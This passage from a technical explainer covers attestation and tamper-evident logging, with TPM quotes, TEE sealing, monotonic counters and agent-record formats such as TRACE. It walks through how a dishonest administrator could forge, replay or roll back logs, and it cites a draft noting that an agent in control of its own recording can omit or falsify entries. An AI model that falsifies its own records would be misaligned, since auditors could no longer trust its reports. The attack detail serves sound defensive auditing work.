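The fix needed one line of code to extract the nonce from the quote and a short rule to compare it with the expected value. With both in place, Veraison accepted a quote in its original session and rejected an identical copy in a later one. Sokolov also read the code for Veraison's other TPM format and found the same omission, but did not run that test on it. The code for the three non-TPM formats in the audit, including the one for SEV-SNP, did compare the nonce.

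The emulated TPM doesn't weaken this finding much, because the mistake was in the verifier. Sokolov reported it in June 2026. In July, a Veraison contributor proposed a change that extracts the nonce and adds tests for replay, and a maintainer approved it. The change did not include the rule for comparing the two values, so anyone who uses this format should confirm that their installation compares them.

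A nonce is one of the three ways to show freshness that Birkholz and colleagues describe:

- **Timestamps.** The attester includes the time in the signed evidence, and the verifier rejects anything older than a set limit. Both sides need clocks that agree and that an attacker cannot change. Many TEEs have no trustworthy clock inside.
- **Nonces.** The verifier sends an unpredictable number and measures the delay with its own clock. The attester needs no clock, but each check takes an extra exchange of messages, and the verifier has to remember the numbers it has sent.
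- **Epoch identifiers.** A separate service regularly sends a new identifier to everyone, and attesters include the latest one in their evidence. This saves the verifier from tracking a nonce for each machine. But an attacker who delays the messages to a verifier can make it accept old evidence as current.

A nonce suits the refund audit because the auditor is checking one server and shouldn't rely on a clock that the administrator can set. If the verifier sends the nonce at 10:00:00 and receives the quote at 10:00:02, the TPM signed the quote within those two seconds.

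The measurements in a quote may be much older than its signature. If the server last restarted on Monday, a quote signed on Friday contains the measurements from Monday's boot. Birkholz and colleagues note more generally that a fresh nonce shows when the attester signed the values, but not when it collected them. An attacker could have altered a running program between Monday and Friday without changing any PCR.

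### Checking the firmware version

A genuine chip with outdated firmware can still produce a valid signature. If that firmware has a known flaw, an attacker could have extracted the signing key or falsified the measurements. The verifier therefore checks that the version numbers in the evidence meet a required minimum. A TPM quote includes the TPM's firmware version, and TEE evidence includes the versions of the processor's security components.

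Someone has to keep the minimum version up to date, because a version that was acceptable when the audit began may not be after researchers publish a new attack.

### Replaying the event log

The TPM signs a digest of its registers, but nobody can work out from the digest what the server started. The event log provides that detail by listing each measurement with some information about it. The server keeps this log in ordinary storage, so the administrator can edit it.

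To check the event log, the verifier starts each PCR at its initial value and repeats every extension in the log. It then hashes the final PCR values together and compares the result with the digest in the quote. In the toy example, suppose the administrator started the altered bootloader but changed its measurement in the event log from 215 to 214. The replay would give 141, but the real register would hold 172, so the digests would not match.

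The verifier also needs the whole event log, which is harder to get than it sounds. Lacko and Švenda recorded the traffic between virtual machines and an emulated TPM to see what Linux systems measure. They studied versions of systemd, the software that starts and manages services on most major Linux distributions, from 2020 to 2025, and started the system 1,000 times with each version.

The main event log matched the recorded traffic for the measurements it was supposed to contain. But some measurements were in two other files, one kept by systemd and the other by the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a part of Linux that can measure programs and other files as the system opens them. On Fedora and Ubuntu, IMA extended PCR 10 many times without adding anything to the main log. A verifier that requests only the main log therefore cannot reproduce the value of PCR 10, even if nobody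 has tampered with the server.

Some expected measurements were missing. In one Fedora 43 configuration, Lacko and Švenda expected from the documentation to find a measurement of the kernel's start-up options in PCR 12, but there was none. The replay still succeeds when a measurement is missing from both the event log and the TPM register, because it checks only that the two match. It cannot confirm that the software measured everything it should have.

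### Comparing the measurements with reference values

Finally, the verifier decides whether the recorded software is acceptable. The simplest method is to compare the PCR digest with a single expected value. Sokolov used this method for a quote covering four registers, three of which held stand-ins for firmware, a bootloader and a kernel. When Sokolov changed what went into the fourth register, the digest no longer matched and Veraison rejected the evidence.

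A single expected value is easy to check against, but it stops matching after any update. It also works badly for PCR 10, because IMA measures files in the order the system opens them, and that order can vary between starts of an untampered system. For such a register, the verifier can compare each measurement in the event log with a list of approved hashes. Birkholz and colleagues allow both methods, as well as ranges and rules that compare one value with another.

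Reference values take continual work to maintain. Lacko and Švenda found that systemd's bootloader had measured the kernel's start-up options into PCR 8 since a 2016 release, but the documentation didn't mention this until 2021. A 2022 release moved the measurement to PCR 12, so a verifier with the old reference values would have raised an alarm after a routine update.

A dishonest administrator can exploit false alarms like this. If the auditor's comparison fails on Friday, the administrator can blame an update and offer new reference values. The auditor should instead get those values from the software's developer, or build the approved program from its source code and compute the hash.

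A match shows that the server loaded the approved program, but that program may have bugs. The refund auditor has more reason to rely on the match if someone has examined the logging program and found that it records every payment it handles.

### What a perfect result leaves out

If all the checks succeed, the auditor has good evidence that the refund server's own TPM signed the quote on Friday, and that the server had started approved firmware, an approved kernel and the approved logging program. The administrator may still have replaced the log on Thursday.

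Ordinary boot measurements cover the programs and settings that start the server, but not the files those programs write later, such as the log. The administrator can replace the original 10,000 entries with a version that omits entry 7,214 without changing any PCR value. A TEE has the same limitation if the protected logging program stores its log on the host's ordinary disk, because the processor measures the program when it loads and does not include the log file in that measurement.

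An administrator could configure IMA to measure the log file too, but the verifier would then need a reference value for it. The developer of the logging program can publish the program's hash weeks before an audit, but the log's hash changes with every refund, so nobody can publish it that far ahead. On Friday, the administrator may be the only party offering the auditor a current value.

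## How is a log tied to the attested machine?

Boot measurements don't cover the log, so an auditor learns nothing about the log from a quote unless the server adds something that represents it, such as the log head, which is short enough to include. The server can put the head in the requester's data when it asks for a quote, extend each new head into a PCR, or sign each head with a key that exists only inside a TEE. On Friday the refund administrator has a complete and consistent log of 10,000 entries that omits the payment. Whether this log passes the auditor's check depends on which method the company uses and what the auditor recorded beforehand.

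### The log head in a quote

The requester's data in a TPM quote usually holds only the verifier's nonce. To cover the log as well, the server combines the two:

1. The verifier sends a fresh nonce.
2. The logging program takes the log head and the number of entries, and computes D = H(head ‖ count ‖ nonce).
3. It asks the TPM for a quote with D as the requester's data.
4. The TPM signs D together with the digest of the register values.
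5. The server returns the quote, the head, the count and the log. The verifier recomputes D, then recomputes the hash chain to confirm that it ends at that head.

A different log has a different head and so a different D, which means nobody can attach this quote to another log later.

But the administrator can get a new quote for a false log by replacing the log on Friday before answering the auditor's request. D then comes from the false head, the TPM signs it, and every check succeeds. A TPM cannot verify whether the 32 bytes it receives came from the logging program or from a command the administrator typed, and an administrator can normally use every key that the logging program can.

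The auditor can detect the replacement if it already has a quote from before the forgery. Suppose the verifier requested one on Wednesday evening and kept it. The head in that quote covers entry 7,214, and Friday's log cannot produce the same head. The quote serves as a checkpoint and also identifies the machine and the software it had started. But the auditor needs only the head to detect the replacement, so a copy of it in an email would have worked as well.

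The company could strengthen this method by building a server on which administrators cannot log in or run commands. The auditor could confirm from the PCR values that the server had started this approved system, so only approved software could have requested the quote. The administrator could still shut the server down on Thursday, start it from a USB drive, edit the log on the disk and restart the approved system, which would then request a valid quote for the false log. To prevent that, the company could encrypt the disk with a key that the TPM releases only to the approved system. The administrator could still restore an older copy of the encrypted disk.

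### Four cases on an emulated TPM

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) tried this method on a single record of an agent's action. The record listed what the agent did, who authorised it and the outcome. Sokolov hashed the outcome, combined the hash with a nonce and put the result in the requester's data of a quote from an emulated TPM. A simulated boot had already extended PCRs 0 to 3, with a stand-in for the AI model's measurement in PCR 3. A small program, used in place of a full verifier, checked the signature, the requester's data and the register values.

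| Case | What Sokolov did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Good run | Kept the approved state and answered a fresh nonce | Attested |
| Changed model | Put a different value into PCR 3 | Contested |
| Replay | Answered a new nonce with the quote from the good run | Expired |
| Forged outcome | Presented a false outcome with the quote from the good run | Rejected |

The forged outcome case most resembles the refund forgery, but its forger can use only an old quote. Sokolov did not test a forger who asks the TPM for a new quote over the false outcome. The design would not have stopped this, because the registers would have had their approved values and the new quote would have matched both the nonce and the false outcome. The omission is serious because the threat model in Sokolov's later preprint on Veraison explicitly allows the attacker to request quotes.

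Sokolov also acknowledges that the TPM was emulated, the record was synthetic, and the value in PCR 3 was not the hash of a real model. Nor is the technique new, by Sokolov's account, since SGX programs already put application data into their evidence in the same way. Even a good result shows only that someone presented this outcome for signing while the machine reported this state, not that the model produced the outcome.

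### Each log head in a PCR

Software can only extend a PCR, so a register that has absorbed every log head should be harder to bring into line with a false log. After each entry, the logging program extends one register with the new head:

PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ hᵢ)

On Friday the verifier takes the log, repeats all 10,000 extensions and compares the result with the quote. It replays the boot event log in the same way.

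The three-entry log from the earlier forgery shows the effect. The toy hash again multiplies by 31, adds, and keeps the last three digits. The register starts at 000.

| Entry | Original head | PCR with the original log | Forged head | PCR needed for the forged log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 040 | 040 | 040 | 040 |
| 2 | 140 | 380 | 330 | 570 |
| 3 | 365 | 145 | 255 | 925 |

The server's register holds 145, but it would have to hold 925 to match the forged log. As with the altered bootloader, an extra value that makes up the difference is easy to find with the toy hash but not with SHA-256. As long as the server keeps running, the auditor can use this method to detect that Friday's log is forged, even without having kept anything from Wednesday.

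A restart removes that protection. The register goes back to its starting value, the approved software boots normally, and the administrator then extends the forged heads into the register. If each extension takes ten milliseconds, 10,000 of them take under two minutes. The quote will show a higher reset count, but the administrator can say the restart was for an update.

Restarts also create a problem for an honest company. After each one, the logging program has to fill the register again, either by extending it with all the old heads or by starting from the last one. Either way, it reads the heads from a disk that someone could have edited while the server was off. If the server has restarted since entry 7,214, the register is no longer reliable evidence about the payment unless someone outside the company has a quote from before the restart.

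The choice of register also matters. Under the Trusted Computing Group's rules for PCs, PCRs 0 to 15 keep their contents until a restart, but software can reset PCR 16, meant for debugging, and PCR 23, meant for applications, at any time. A developer looking for a free register could easily pick PCR 23. The administrator could then reset it and enter the forged heads without restarting the machine, so the reset count would stay the same. A register from 8 to 15 is safer if the operating system doesn't already extend it.

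An administrator who cannot forge the register can still extend it with one random value. The genuine log would then fail the check, and the auditor could not easily tell this sabotage from a real replacement or a software bug.

### A reference value that contains the answer

In the run with the Veraison verifier, Sokolov extended the hash of the outcome into PCR 4 and put only the nonce in the requester's data. Before the test, Sokolov gave Veraison the public half of the attestation key and a reference digest covering PCR 4 and three registers of simulated boot measurements.

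Veraison accepted the original outcome and rejected a different one. For an audit, the missing nonce check is a smaller problem than the source of the reference digest. Sokolov had computed it from the good run, so the value Veraison checked against already included the hash of the correct outcome.

That is reasonable for a bootloader, but the auditor is trying to find out what the refund log contains. If the administrator supplied a reference digest of the false log on Friday, Veraison would accept the false log and reject the real one. The test supports only the conclusion that a standard verifier can detect a departure from an outcome it already knows. For a growing log, the verifier would instead have to replay the heads and compare them with the register, and it would still need an independent way to rule out a restart.

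On a real PC, PCR 4 would also contain measurements from the boot process. It was empty in Sokolov's test because the emulated TPM had not booted a computer. Sokolov had prepared a run on a physical TPM for an IETF hackathon in July 2026. Real hardware would make the attestation key harder to steal, but would not change where the reference value came from.

A company that combines Sokolov's two designs needs a rule that recomputes D, the hash of the head, count and nonce. Sokolov's repair for Veraison compares the whole of the requester's data field with the session nonce, so if the server has put D in that field, the comparison will fail even for a genuine quote.

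It also needs to check the overall status in Veraison's answer, not just the more detailed scores. When Sokolov swapped the outcome, the overall status was a failure, but the detailed score for the software was 33, in the range for a warning. After the repair, a replayed quote failed overall, but its detailed score was the same as a good quote's, so a program that checked only that score would miss the replay.

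### Why the same field is stronger in a TEE

In a TEE, only software inside the protected region can fill this field, so the administrator cannot set it directly. The field holds 64 bytes, enough for a 32-byte log head and a 32-byte nonce.

Suppose the refund company runs its logging program in an SGX enclave. The program keeps the current head and entry count in protected memory, and the rest of the server can only add an entry or request the head. On Friday the administrator forwards the auditor's nonce. Since the administrator has no way to replace the head, the program puts the real one in the evidence, and the false log does not match it.

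The protection depends on how the developer wrote the program. A different program might compute and report the head of whatever log file is on the disk. Its evidence would be genuine and its measurement could match a published reference value, even if the log were false. The auditor therefore needs to know what the measured program does with a log, as well as which program it is.

Even the better program loses its memory when the enclave closes. When it restarts, it has to get the log's head from outside the enclave, and the administrator controls the disk.

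### A signing key created inside the TEE

The program can solve part of this problem with a signing key that no one outside the TEE ever sees:

1. The program starts in the TEE and generates a key pair.
2. It puts a hash of the public key and the verifier's nonce in the 64-byte field and obtains evidence from the processor.
3. The verifier checks the evidence and stores the public key.
4. For each new entry, the program computes the next head from the one it holds, then signs the new head and the entry count.
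5. It seals the private key, the head and the count, and the host saves the encrypted result on disk. It repeats this as the log grows.
6. After a restart, the program unseals them and continues from the same entry.

Sealing means encrypting data so that only a machine with specified hardware and software can decrypt it. In SGX, the processor derives the encryption key from a secret inside the chip and the identity of the enclave. An administrator can copy the sealed file but cannot read it. If they alter the logging program in the enclave, its measurement changes and the processor gives it a different key, which cannot decrypt the file.

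This method also saves work because the verifier appraises the hardware evidence only once. After that, any auditor with the public key can check the log without contacting the server.

Friday's false log has no valid signatures because the administrator cannot extract the key and the program will only add entries to the log it already has. But the administrator can start a second copy of the approved program, which generates its own key and obtains genuine attestation evidence for it. The administrator then feeds this copy 10,000 entries that omit the payment, and it signs every one. If the program takes the time from the host, the administrator can also set the clock back so that the dates look right.

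The only thing wrong with this log is its public key, which isn't the one the verifier stored at the start. An auditor who accepts any key that comes with valid attestation evidence will accept the forgery. The administrator could instead keep the original key by restoring an old sealed file along with the backup and having the program continue from there. Detecting that requires a way to recognise that a genuine copy is out of date.

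Sealing a key to one exact program also makes updates awkward, because the new version cannot unseal the old version's key. SGX therefore lets a program seal its data to the developer's signing key, so that other programs signed by the same developer can open it. But the developer could then sign a program that extracts the log key. If the refund company wrote its own logging software, it is both the developer and the operator, so it could extract the key itself.

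*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. Before each score leaves the TEE, software inside the TEE signs a record that links the score to the hash of the application, the hash of the cleaned-up text that the model received, and the measurement of the model and scoring rules. If an employee changed the score afterwards, the signature would no longer match the record.

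A grant applicant has the original application, can hash it and is waiting for a result, so the applicant will probably notice if the record is missing or refers to another file. The refund auditor can't rely on this kind of check, because nobody outside the refund company is waiting for a particular entry, such as entry 7,214. A signature on each record protects that record's content, but the auditor also has to establish that no records are missing.

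### SGX-Log

Karande, Bauman and colleagues built an early logging system of this kind, *SGX-Log* (2017). It differs from the scheme above in several ways that affect who can check the log.

The program inside the enclave receives ordinary system messages and groups them into blocks. It gives each message a tag (a MAC) using a key that changes after every message, much as in Schneier and Kelsey's scheme. The keys form two levels of chains, with one key per block and one per message within it, so checking a message late in the log doesn't require the keys of every earlier message. When a block is full, the program seals it and writes it to disk with its tags. It also seals the next block's key so it can continue after a restart.

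An honest company can use the tags to check whether someone has changed a block, but they are less useful to an outside auditor. Checking a MAC requires the secret key, which is in the enclave, and only an enclave on the same machine can unseal the blocks. The auditor would have to ask the administrator's server to check its own log and would then need evidence that the answer came from the approved program. Karande and colleagues discuss remote attestation as a way for enclaves on different machines to exchange logs safely, but their procedure for writing or checking a log does not include it. The auditor could check the log directly if it were signed and the public key were certified, as in the scheme above.

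SGX-Log also has a weakness when it first runs, because it sets up its root key from a key that a user enters. Anyone who kept a copy of the entered key could compute every later message key, as an operator who keeps A₀ can in Schneier and Kelsey's scheme. Only the sealing and a counter would then stop a forged block. Generating the root key inside the enclave would avoid this.

The system holds recent messages in protected memory until they fill a block, which held up to 100 messages in the prototype. An administrator who saw an incriminating refund go through could cut the power before the program sealed the block, and those entries would be permanently lost. The program would report an improper shutdown when it restarted. A refund agent might take hours to fill a block that a busy web server fills in seconds, so its log should use much smaller blocks.

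SGX slowed logging only slightly in tests. With messages from six common programs, writing logs took 4.84% longer on average, and reading them took 6.29% longer. Karande and colleagues simulated the counter in software with no delay, so these figures leave out the time a real one would add. They also assume that the programs sending messages are honest, because an enclave that receives a false refund record will still seal it.

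### A genuine machine, but the wrong one

A second server with its own genuine TPM can start the approved software and hold a log in which the unauthorised payment never appeared. If the administrator forwards Friday's nonce to that server, its quote passes the signature, freshness and measurement checks. The quote is genuine, but the verifier would be wrong to assume it came from the machine the refund agent was using.

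Bryan Parno described the general problem in 2008, in *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform*, and called it the cuckoo attack. In his version, malicious software on a user's computer forwards the attestation request to a TPM that the attacker controls elsewhere, and the user believes the answer came from their own computer. The cryptography works, but the user can't tell which physical machine a key belongs to. One remedy he considered was a label on the computer's case that encodes the identity of its TPM.

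An auditor makes this connection by enrolling the machine, which means recording its key before there is anything to dispute. For the refund server, the procedure could be:

1. Someone whom the auditor trusts visits the server, or gets the TPM's endorsement key from the supplier's delivery records.
2. The verifier uses an encrypted challenge to confirm that the attestation key belongs to the same TPM.
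3. The auditor stores the attestation key together with the name of the log, its starting hash and an entry count of zero. If the log has its own signing key in a TEE, the auditor stores that public key too.
4. From then on, the verifier accepts evidence for this log only under the stored keys.

Storing a particular key this way is called pinning. The copy has to be outside the company's control, or the administrator could replace it along with the log.

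The date of enrolment determines what it can prove. If the auditor first asks for a key on Friday morning, the administrator can enrol the substitute server. If enrolment happens on Wednesday evening, the auditor can be sure of dealing with the same machine afterwards, but must trust the company about the earlier entries unless the auditor also records the log head that evening.

Veraison shows how a verifier can store such a connection. In Sokolov's setup, each machine's public key and reference value are stored under its identifier. The evidence begins with the same identifier, outside the signed part. An attacker can change it, but Veraison will then look up another machine's key or find none, and the original signature will not verify. However, if the company has enrolled two machines, the administrator could submit the second server's evidence under that server's own identifier and get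 a favourable result. The result includes the identifier, so the auditor has to check that it is the refund server's.

Enrolment also needs a plan for broken hardware. An administrator might say that the refund server failed on Thursday and that Friday's machine is its replacement, and servers fail often enough to make this believable. If the old server still works, it can sign the last head of its log, and the new log can begin with that signed value. If the old server no longer works, whether it failed or the administrator deliberately disabled it, the auditor can rely only on the last head that someone outside the company received. The failure of an enrolled machine shortly before an audit therefore deserves attention.

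### What TRACE and the IETF draft record

Two recent formats for agent records use these methods. One is TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), an open specification that OPAQUE developed with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. On 25 August 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would take over governance of the project. It reported nearly 135,000 downloads of the TRACE package in about ten weeks, but download counts don't measure how many companies use it for real agents. OPAQUE sells confidential computing, and AMD and Intel sell the processors it runs on, so the main backers all benefit if customers come to expect hardware evidence.

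The package page, *TRACE v0.1*, describes version 0.1.1 as a developer preview that may change in incompatible ways. It lists support for more hardware as planned for version 0.2.

The IETF draft is *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026). Its first version, 00, dates from February 2026 and was set to expire on 29 August. The work has continued in another form, as slides from a July 2026 IETF meeting propose using the same record format inside vCon, a general container for conversation records.

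| What the auditor wants to know | TRACE v0.1, example record | Verifiable Agent Conversation Records, version 00 |
|---|---|---|
| Which hardware and software ran | Type of TEE and its measurement, and the model's name and hash | Names of the model and its provider, and optionally of the agent software, but no dedicated field for the hardware or a measurement |
| Which key signed | A public key in the record | An optional key identifier or certificate |
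| What the agent did | A hash of the tool calls and their number | The session's messages, tool calls and results |
| Whether a verifier approved | The verifier's result and the policy it used | No dedicated field |
| Whether an outsider registered the record | A link to a public registry | Optional receipts from an outside service |
| Which record came before | No field | No field |

In TRACE, if the hardware evidence certifies the public key, the auditor can connect the signature on the record to the program in the TEE, as in the method with a signing key. The hash of the tool calls then connects that program to particular actions.

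Suppose the refund agent makes one TRACE record for each session, and entry 7,214 belongs to a session with three tool calls. Changing the payment or leaving out a call would change the hash of the tool calls, and leaving out a call would also contradict the recorded number of calls. But the administrator can delete the whole record without invalidating the records before and after it, because neither refers to it. A subheading in Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* calls TRACE a "tamper-proof receipt". The comparison is fair, because genuine receipts also don't show whether others have been removed.

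An auditor could use the public registry to find missing records. If the refund agent registers every record when it creates it, the auditor can list the registered records and ask for any that the company has not supplied. This protection depends on an outside party to keep the list, and it covers only records that reached the registry before the administrator intervened.

The registry also provides a date that the company didn't choose. A verifier should compare this date with the record's time of issue, because the software that makes the record chooses the time of issue. In the *TRACE v0.1* example, the time of issue works out to 23 June 2025, while the registry link has the date 23 June 2026, which is presumably a mistake in the example.

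The IETF draft covers hardware in less detail. One of its stated goals is to support attestation, and developers can add their own fields, but it doesn't define where the attestation evidence goes or how it relates to the signing key. Two companies could both follow the draft and attach evidence in incompatible ways, or not attach any.

The signature covers the record but not a separate summary in the envelope, which repeats the session's identifier and its start and end times. Someone could change those times without breaking the signature, so an auditor should read them from the signed record. In their draft, Birkholz and colleagues require software to sign only when a conversation has ended or at set checkpoints, and they acknowledge that nobody can detect a change made before signing. A refund agent that runs for days could therefore leave entries unsigned for a long time.

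Slides for an earlier IETF meeting promised "cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior", but the draft's security section says that an agent in control of its own recording can omit or falsify entries, and that a valid signature doesn't make the contents true. The draft's format names the recording tool separately from the agent, which lets an auditor ask whether the two were independent, but it cannot enforce their independence.

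Neither format would let the refund auditor detect a missing session. A company could link the signed records into a hash chain by adding the hash of the previous record to each new one, which the IETF draft's open fields allow. The auditor would still need the hash of the newest record from a source that the administrator could not change. A separate IETF draft on AI agent execution gives the append-only chain to an "evidence custodian" who is independent of the agent's operator.

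## How can a verifier tell the newest log from an older genuine copy?

On Friday the refund administrator stops the logging program, restores the disk from the backup taken at entry 7,000 and starts the program again. The server, the program, the sealed signing key and every entry in the restored log are genuine. To detect that the log is out of date, the program or the auditor needs a record of the newest state that is kept somewhere other than the restored disk.

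### Why attested code accepts the backup

The backup contains the first 7,000 signed entries and the sealed file saved at that point. The processor unseals the file because the machine and the program haven't changed. The program recomputes the hash chain, finds that its head matches the one in the sealed file, and continues running. It then obtains fresh evidence for the auditor's nonce, with an approved measurement and a head that matches the log.

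Brandenburger, Cachin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* that a program in a TEE cannot tell whether it was restarted after a crash or by an attacker. Either way, it starts with empty memory and whatever file the host supplies.

Isolating a whole virtual machine leaves the same gap because the disk is still outside the TEE, according to *Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025). Encrypting the files does not close it either. *CRISP* (2024) describes two tools that protect an enclave's files but keep their integrity data in the same file system, so restoring an old disk also restores the integrity data that matches it. In *SGX enclaves*, a thread on Intel's forum, Intel told Sam5 that the processor does not directly prevent rollback and that the program should use a separate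 counter.

The administrator can also use rollback to carry out a full replacement, without leaving the log 3,000 entries short. The restored program will sign whatever it receives next, so the administrator can feed it the other 2,999 entries again, with a harmless refund in place of entry 7,214. The resulting log has 10,000 entries, with valid signatures under the same key that the auditor stored.

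Other services have the same problem. *Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the messaging app Signal, which lets users recover their keys with a short PIN and limits the number of wrong guesses. A dishonest cloud provider could make a few guesses, crash the program, restore the earlier count of wrong guesses and try again.

### The monotonic counter

A monotonic counter is a protected number that can go up but never down. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a program ties each update of its data to a hardware counter and checks any data it reads against the counter's current value. For the refund log, this works as follows:

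1. For each new entry, the program raises the counter by one and seals the new value together with the key and the log head.
2. After a restart, it unseals the file and reads the counter from the hardware.
3. If the two numbers match, it continues. If the number in the file is lower, the file is old.

The backup carries the number 7,000 and the counter reads 10,000. The program can refuse to start, or it can sign a report of the gap and continue. Refusing is better for Signal's PIN limit. A report is more useful in an audit because companies sometimes have legitimate reasons to restore a backup. It also lets the auditor learn that 3,000 entries are missing, instead of finding a server that won't start.

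The counter reading passes through software that the administrator controls, so the administrator could replace it with 7,000. The hardware therefore has to authenticate each reading, and the reading has to include a nonce from the program so that nobody can reuse an old reading. The program also has to seal the identity of its counter, or the administrator could give the program a new counter to go with the old log.

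A counter is useful only if the signing key is protected. The counter records how many entries the program has written but not what they contain, so an administrator with the key could write 10,000 false entries to match a reading of 10,000.

### If the power fails between the disk and the counter

Writing entry 10,001 changes both the disk and the counter, and the server can crash after changing only one of them.

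If the program raises the counter before it writes the entry, a crash between the two steps leaves the counter at 10,001 and only 10,000 entries on disk, which looks the same as a rollback by one entry. As Brandenburger and colleagues note, the program could then report an attack when the server is honest. A developer could make the program accept a gap of one, but the administrator could then remove the newest entry at any time by cutting the power and restoring the file from just before that entry was written.

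If the program writes to the disk first, the crash leaves 10,001 entries on the disk and a counter at 10,000. The program can recognise an interrupted write and finish it by raising the counter. Unfortunately, the administrator can exploit this too:

1. The administrator submits a harmless refund as entry 10,001, and the program seals it to the disk.
2. Before the counter goes up, the administrator cuts the power and keeps a copy of the disk.
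3. The administrator restores the state from entry 10,000 and restarts the program.
4. This time the agent logs an unauthorised payment as entry 10,001, and the counter rises to 10,001.
5. Before the audit, the administrator restores the copy with the harmless refund. Its number matches the counter, so the program accepts it.

One remedy is to protect the log head along with the number. In a design by Angel and colleagues, the program writes its new state to ordinary storage, signed and numbered, then registers the state's hash and number with a separate service. If the program restarts and finds the storage exactly one step ahead of the service, it completes the registration. Once the service holds the hash of the real payment, the harmless version fails the check. The agent should send the money only after the program confirms the registration. Otherwise, the administrator can make the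 payment and then choose which entry to keep.

### Increments are slow and wear the memory out

Counters have to survive a loss of power, so they are stored in memory that is slow and wears out. Brandenburger and colleagues measured an average of 60 milliseconds per increment for the SGX counter on Windows, and cite reports of 35 to 95 milliseconds for the counters in TPMs. When they added a 60-millisecond delay to a small database to imitate such a counter, the database handled about 12 operations a second, however many clients used it.

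Angel and colleagues report that incrementing a counter takes 80 to 250 milliseconds and that the counters can wear out in a few days. They cite earlier work, including ROTE, a 2017 system by Matetic and colleagues. They also warn that the counters are often reset when someone removes the battery that preserves a computer's firmware settings or reinstalls the TEE's software. A logging program that can't find its counter should therefore report the problem and not create a new counter without saying so.

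These limits rule out one increment per write for a busy database, but probably not for a refund agent. At 250 milliseconds each, three days of increments is about a million. An agent that writes 1,000 entries a day would take over two and a half years to make that many, and would spend about four minutes a day waiting for the counter.

*Ariadne* (Strackx and Piessens, 2016) reduces wear on the protected memory by changing only one bit of it per update. The design must also let a legitimate program resume after a crash, since a log that stops working permanently after a power cut is not much better than one that accepts old data.

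The usual way to save time is to raise the counter once per batch of entries. Suppose the program raises it every 100 entries and the log now has 10,057, so the last increment came at entry 10,000. The administrator can restore the state from entry 10,000 and discard the last 57 entries, or submit different ones in their place, and the counter will still match.

This matters more when the program takes longer to fill a batch. In a test with the Hadoop file system, Angel and colleagues also registered one update per 100 operations, and at top speed this left operations unprotected for only tens of milliseconds. An agent that writes 1,000 entries a day takes almost two and a half hours to write 100. If the unauthorised payment is entry 10,030, the administrator has more than an hour and a half to remove it before the next increment. The refund program could raise the counter immediately for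 every payment and batch only routine entries such as order lookups.

### Which machines have a counter

A TEE does not always come with a counter. The SGX counter is provided by Intel's management engine, a controller separate from the processor. Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces*, a support article last reviewed in August 2021, lists the counter functions as missing from the SGX development kit for Linux, which most cloud servers run. TDX and SEV-SNP do not give an isolated virtual machine a persistent counter of its own.

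The TPM 2.0 specification includes counters that survive restarts, so many PCs and servers have them. A virtual TPM can offer the same function, but it keeps its counter in a file, so the auditor has to trust whoever stores that file not to restore an old copy.

A hardware counter also stays behind when the program moves to another machine. Cloud providers often move programs to balance load or repair hardware. Alder, Kurnikov and colleagues (2018) found that an earlier method for moving SGX enclaves transferred their memory but not their sealed data and counters, and showed how to exploit this. If the refund server fails completely, its counter is lost, and a replacement server has no hardware record that the log reached entry 10,000.

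### One statement for each number

Some designs protect the contents of an entry together with its number. In 2007 Chun and colleagues proposed attested append-only memory (A2M), a small trusted component that stores a numbered log. Software can add entries to this log but cannot change earlier ones, and the component signs statements about what each numbered entry contains.

*TrInc* (Levin, Douceur and colleagues, 2009) reduces the trusted component to little more than a counter and a key. To record entry 7,214, the logging program sends the component the new log head and requests that the counter move from 7,213 to 7,214. The component signs a statement containing the head and both numbers. Because the counter can never return to 7,213, nobody can obtain a second statement for that step. Levin and colleagues call these statements "once-in-a-lifetime attestations".

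Unlike a TPM, which will put a false log head in a quote on Friday, a TrInc component that has already signed a log head with counter value 7,214 will not sign a different one with that value. The statements for the first 7,000 entries remain valid as the log grows, so the auditor also has to ask for a fresh signed reading of the counter, which will be 10,000. But TrInc was a proposal for new hardware, and an ordinary TPM raises its counter without signing the hash of an entry in the same step.

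*Memoir*, which Bryan Parno and colleagues published in 2011, uses the protected memory of an existing TPM. The full history of requests stays on the ordinary disk, and the TPM holds a hash of it. After a crash, the program can repeat the interrupted request if the history matches the hash.

Repeating a request is safe only if it gives the same result each time. Otherwise, the administrator could keep crashing the program and repeating the request until they liked the result. A logging program can meet this condition if every input, including the timestamp, arrives as part of the request. Because a language model often can't guarantee the same result, a company using Memoir should put the logger inside the protected program and leave the agent outside. Memoir also has to keep writes to the TPM rare, because the TPM's memory is too slow for one write per request.

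### Counters kept by other machines

A group of machines can keep a record of the newest state in ordinary protected memory, which is fast and does not wear out. In ROTE, enclaves on several machines store counter values for one another. If an enclave restarts with an old file, the others can supply the newer number. To tolerate *f* compromised machines and *u* unreachable ones, ROTE needs *f* + 2*u* + 1 machines, so tolerating one of each requires four. Angel and colleagues criticise ROTE for having no procedure to replace failed machines, which cloud providers have to do regularly.

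Their own system, Nimble, stores its records in ordinary cloud storage and keeps the newest hash of each record in the memory of small programs called endorsers, each in its own TEE. Their tests used three endorsers in different data-centre zones. With Nimble, the refund log would work like this:

1. The logging program sends the hash for entry 10,001 and the position it should occupy.
2. Each endorser checks that it currently holds position 10,000, stores the new hash and signs a receipt.
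3. The logging program accepts the entry when two of the three endorsers have signed.
4. To find the newest entry later, the program or an auditor sends a nonce and again requires two matching signatures.

Any two endorsers include at least one that signed the newest entry, and an endorser has no command to return to an earlier position. So the administrator can't collect two signatures for position 7,000, even with full control of the cloud storage.

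This reasoning assumes that nobody has broken into an endorser's TEE. If only endorsers A and B received the newest entry, an attacker who controlled B could combine B's false signature with a genuine but outdated one from C. *Pirateship* (Mishra, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) presents a replicated ledger for cases where some TEEs may be compromised.

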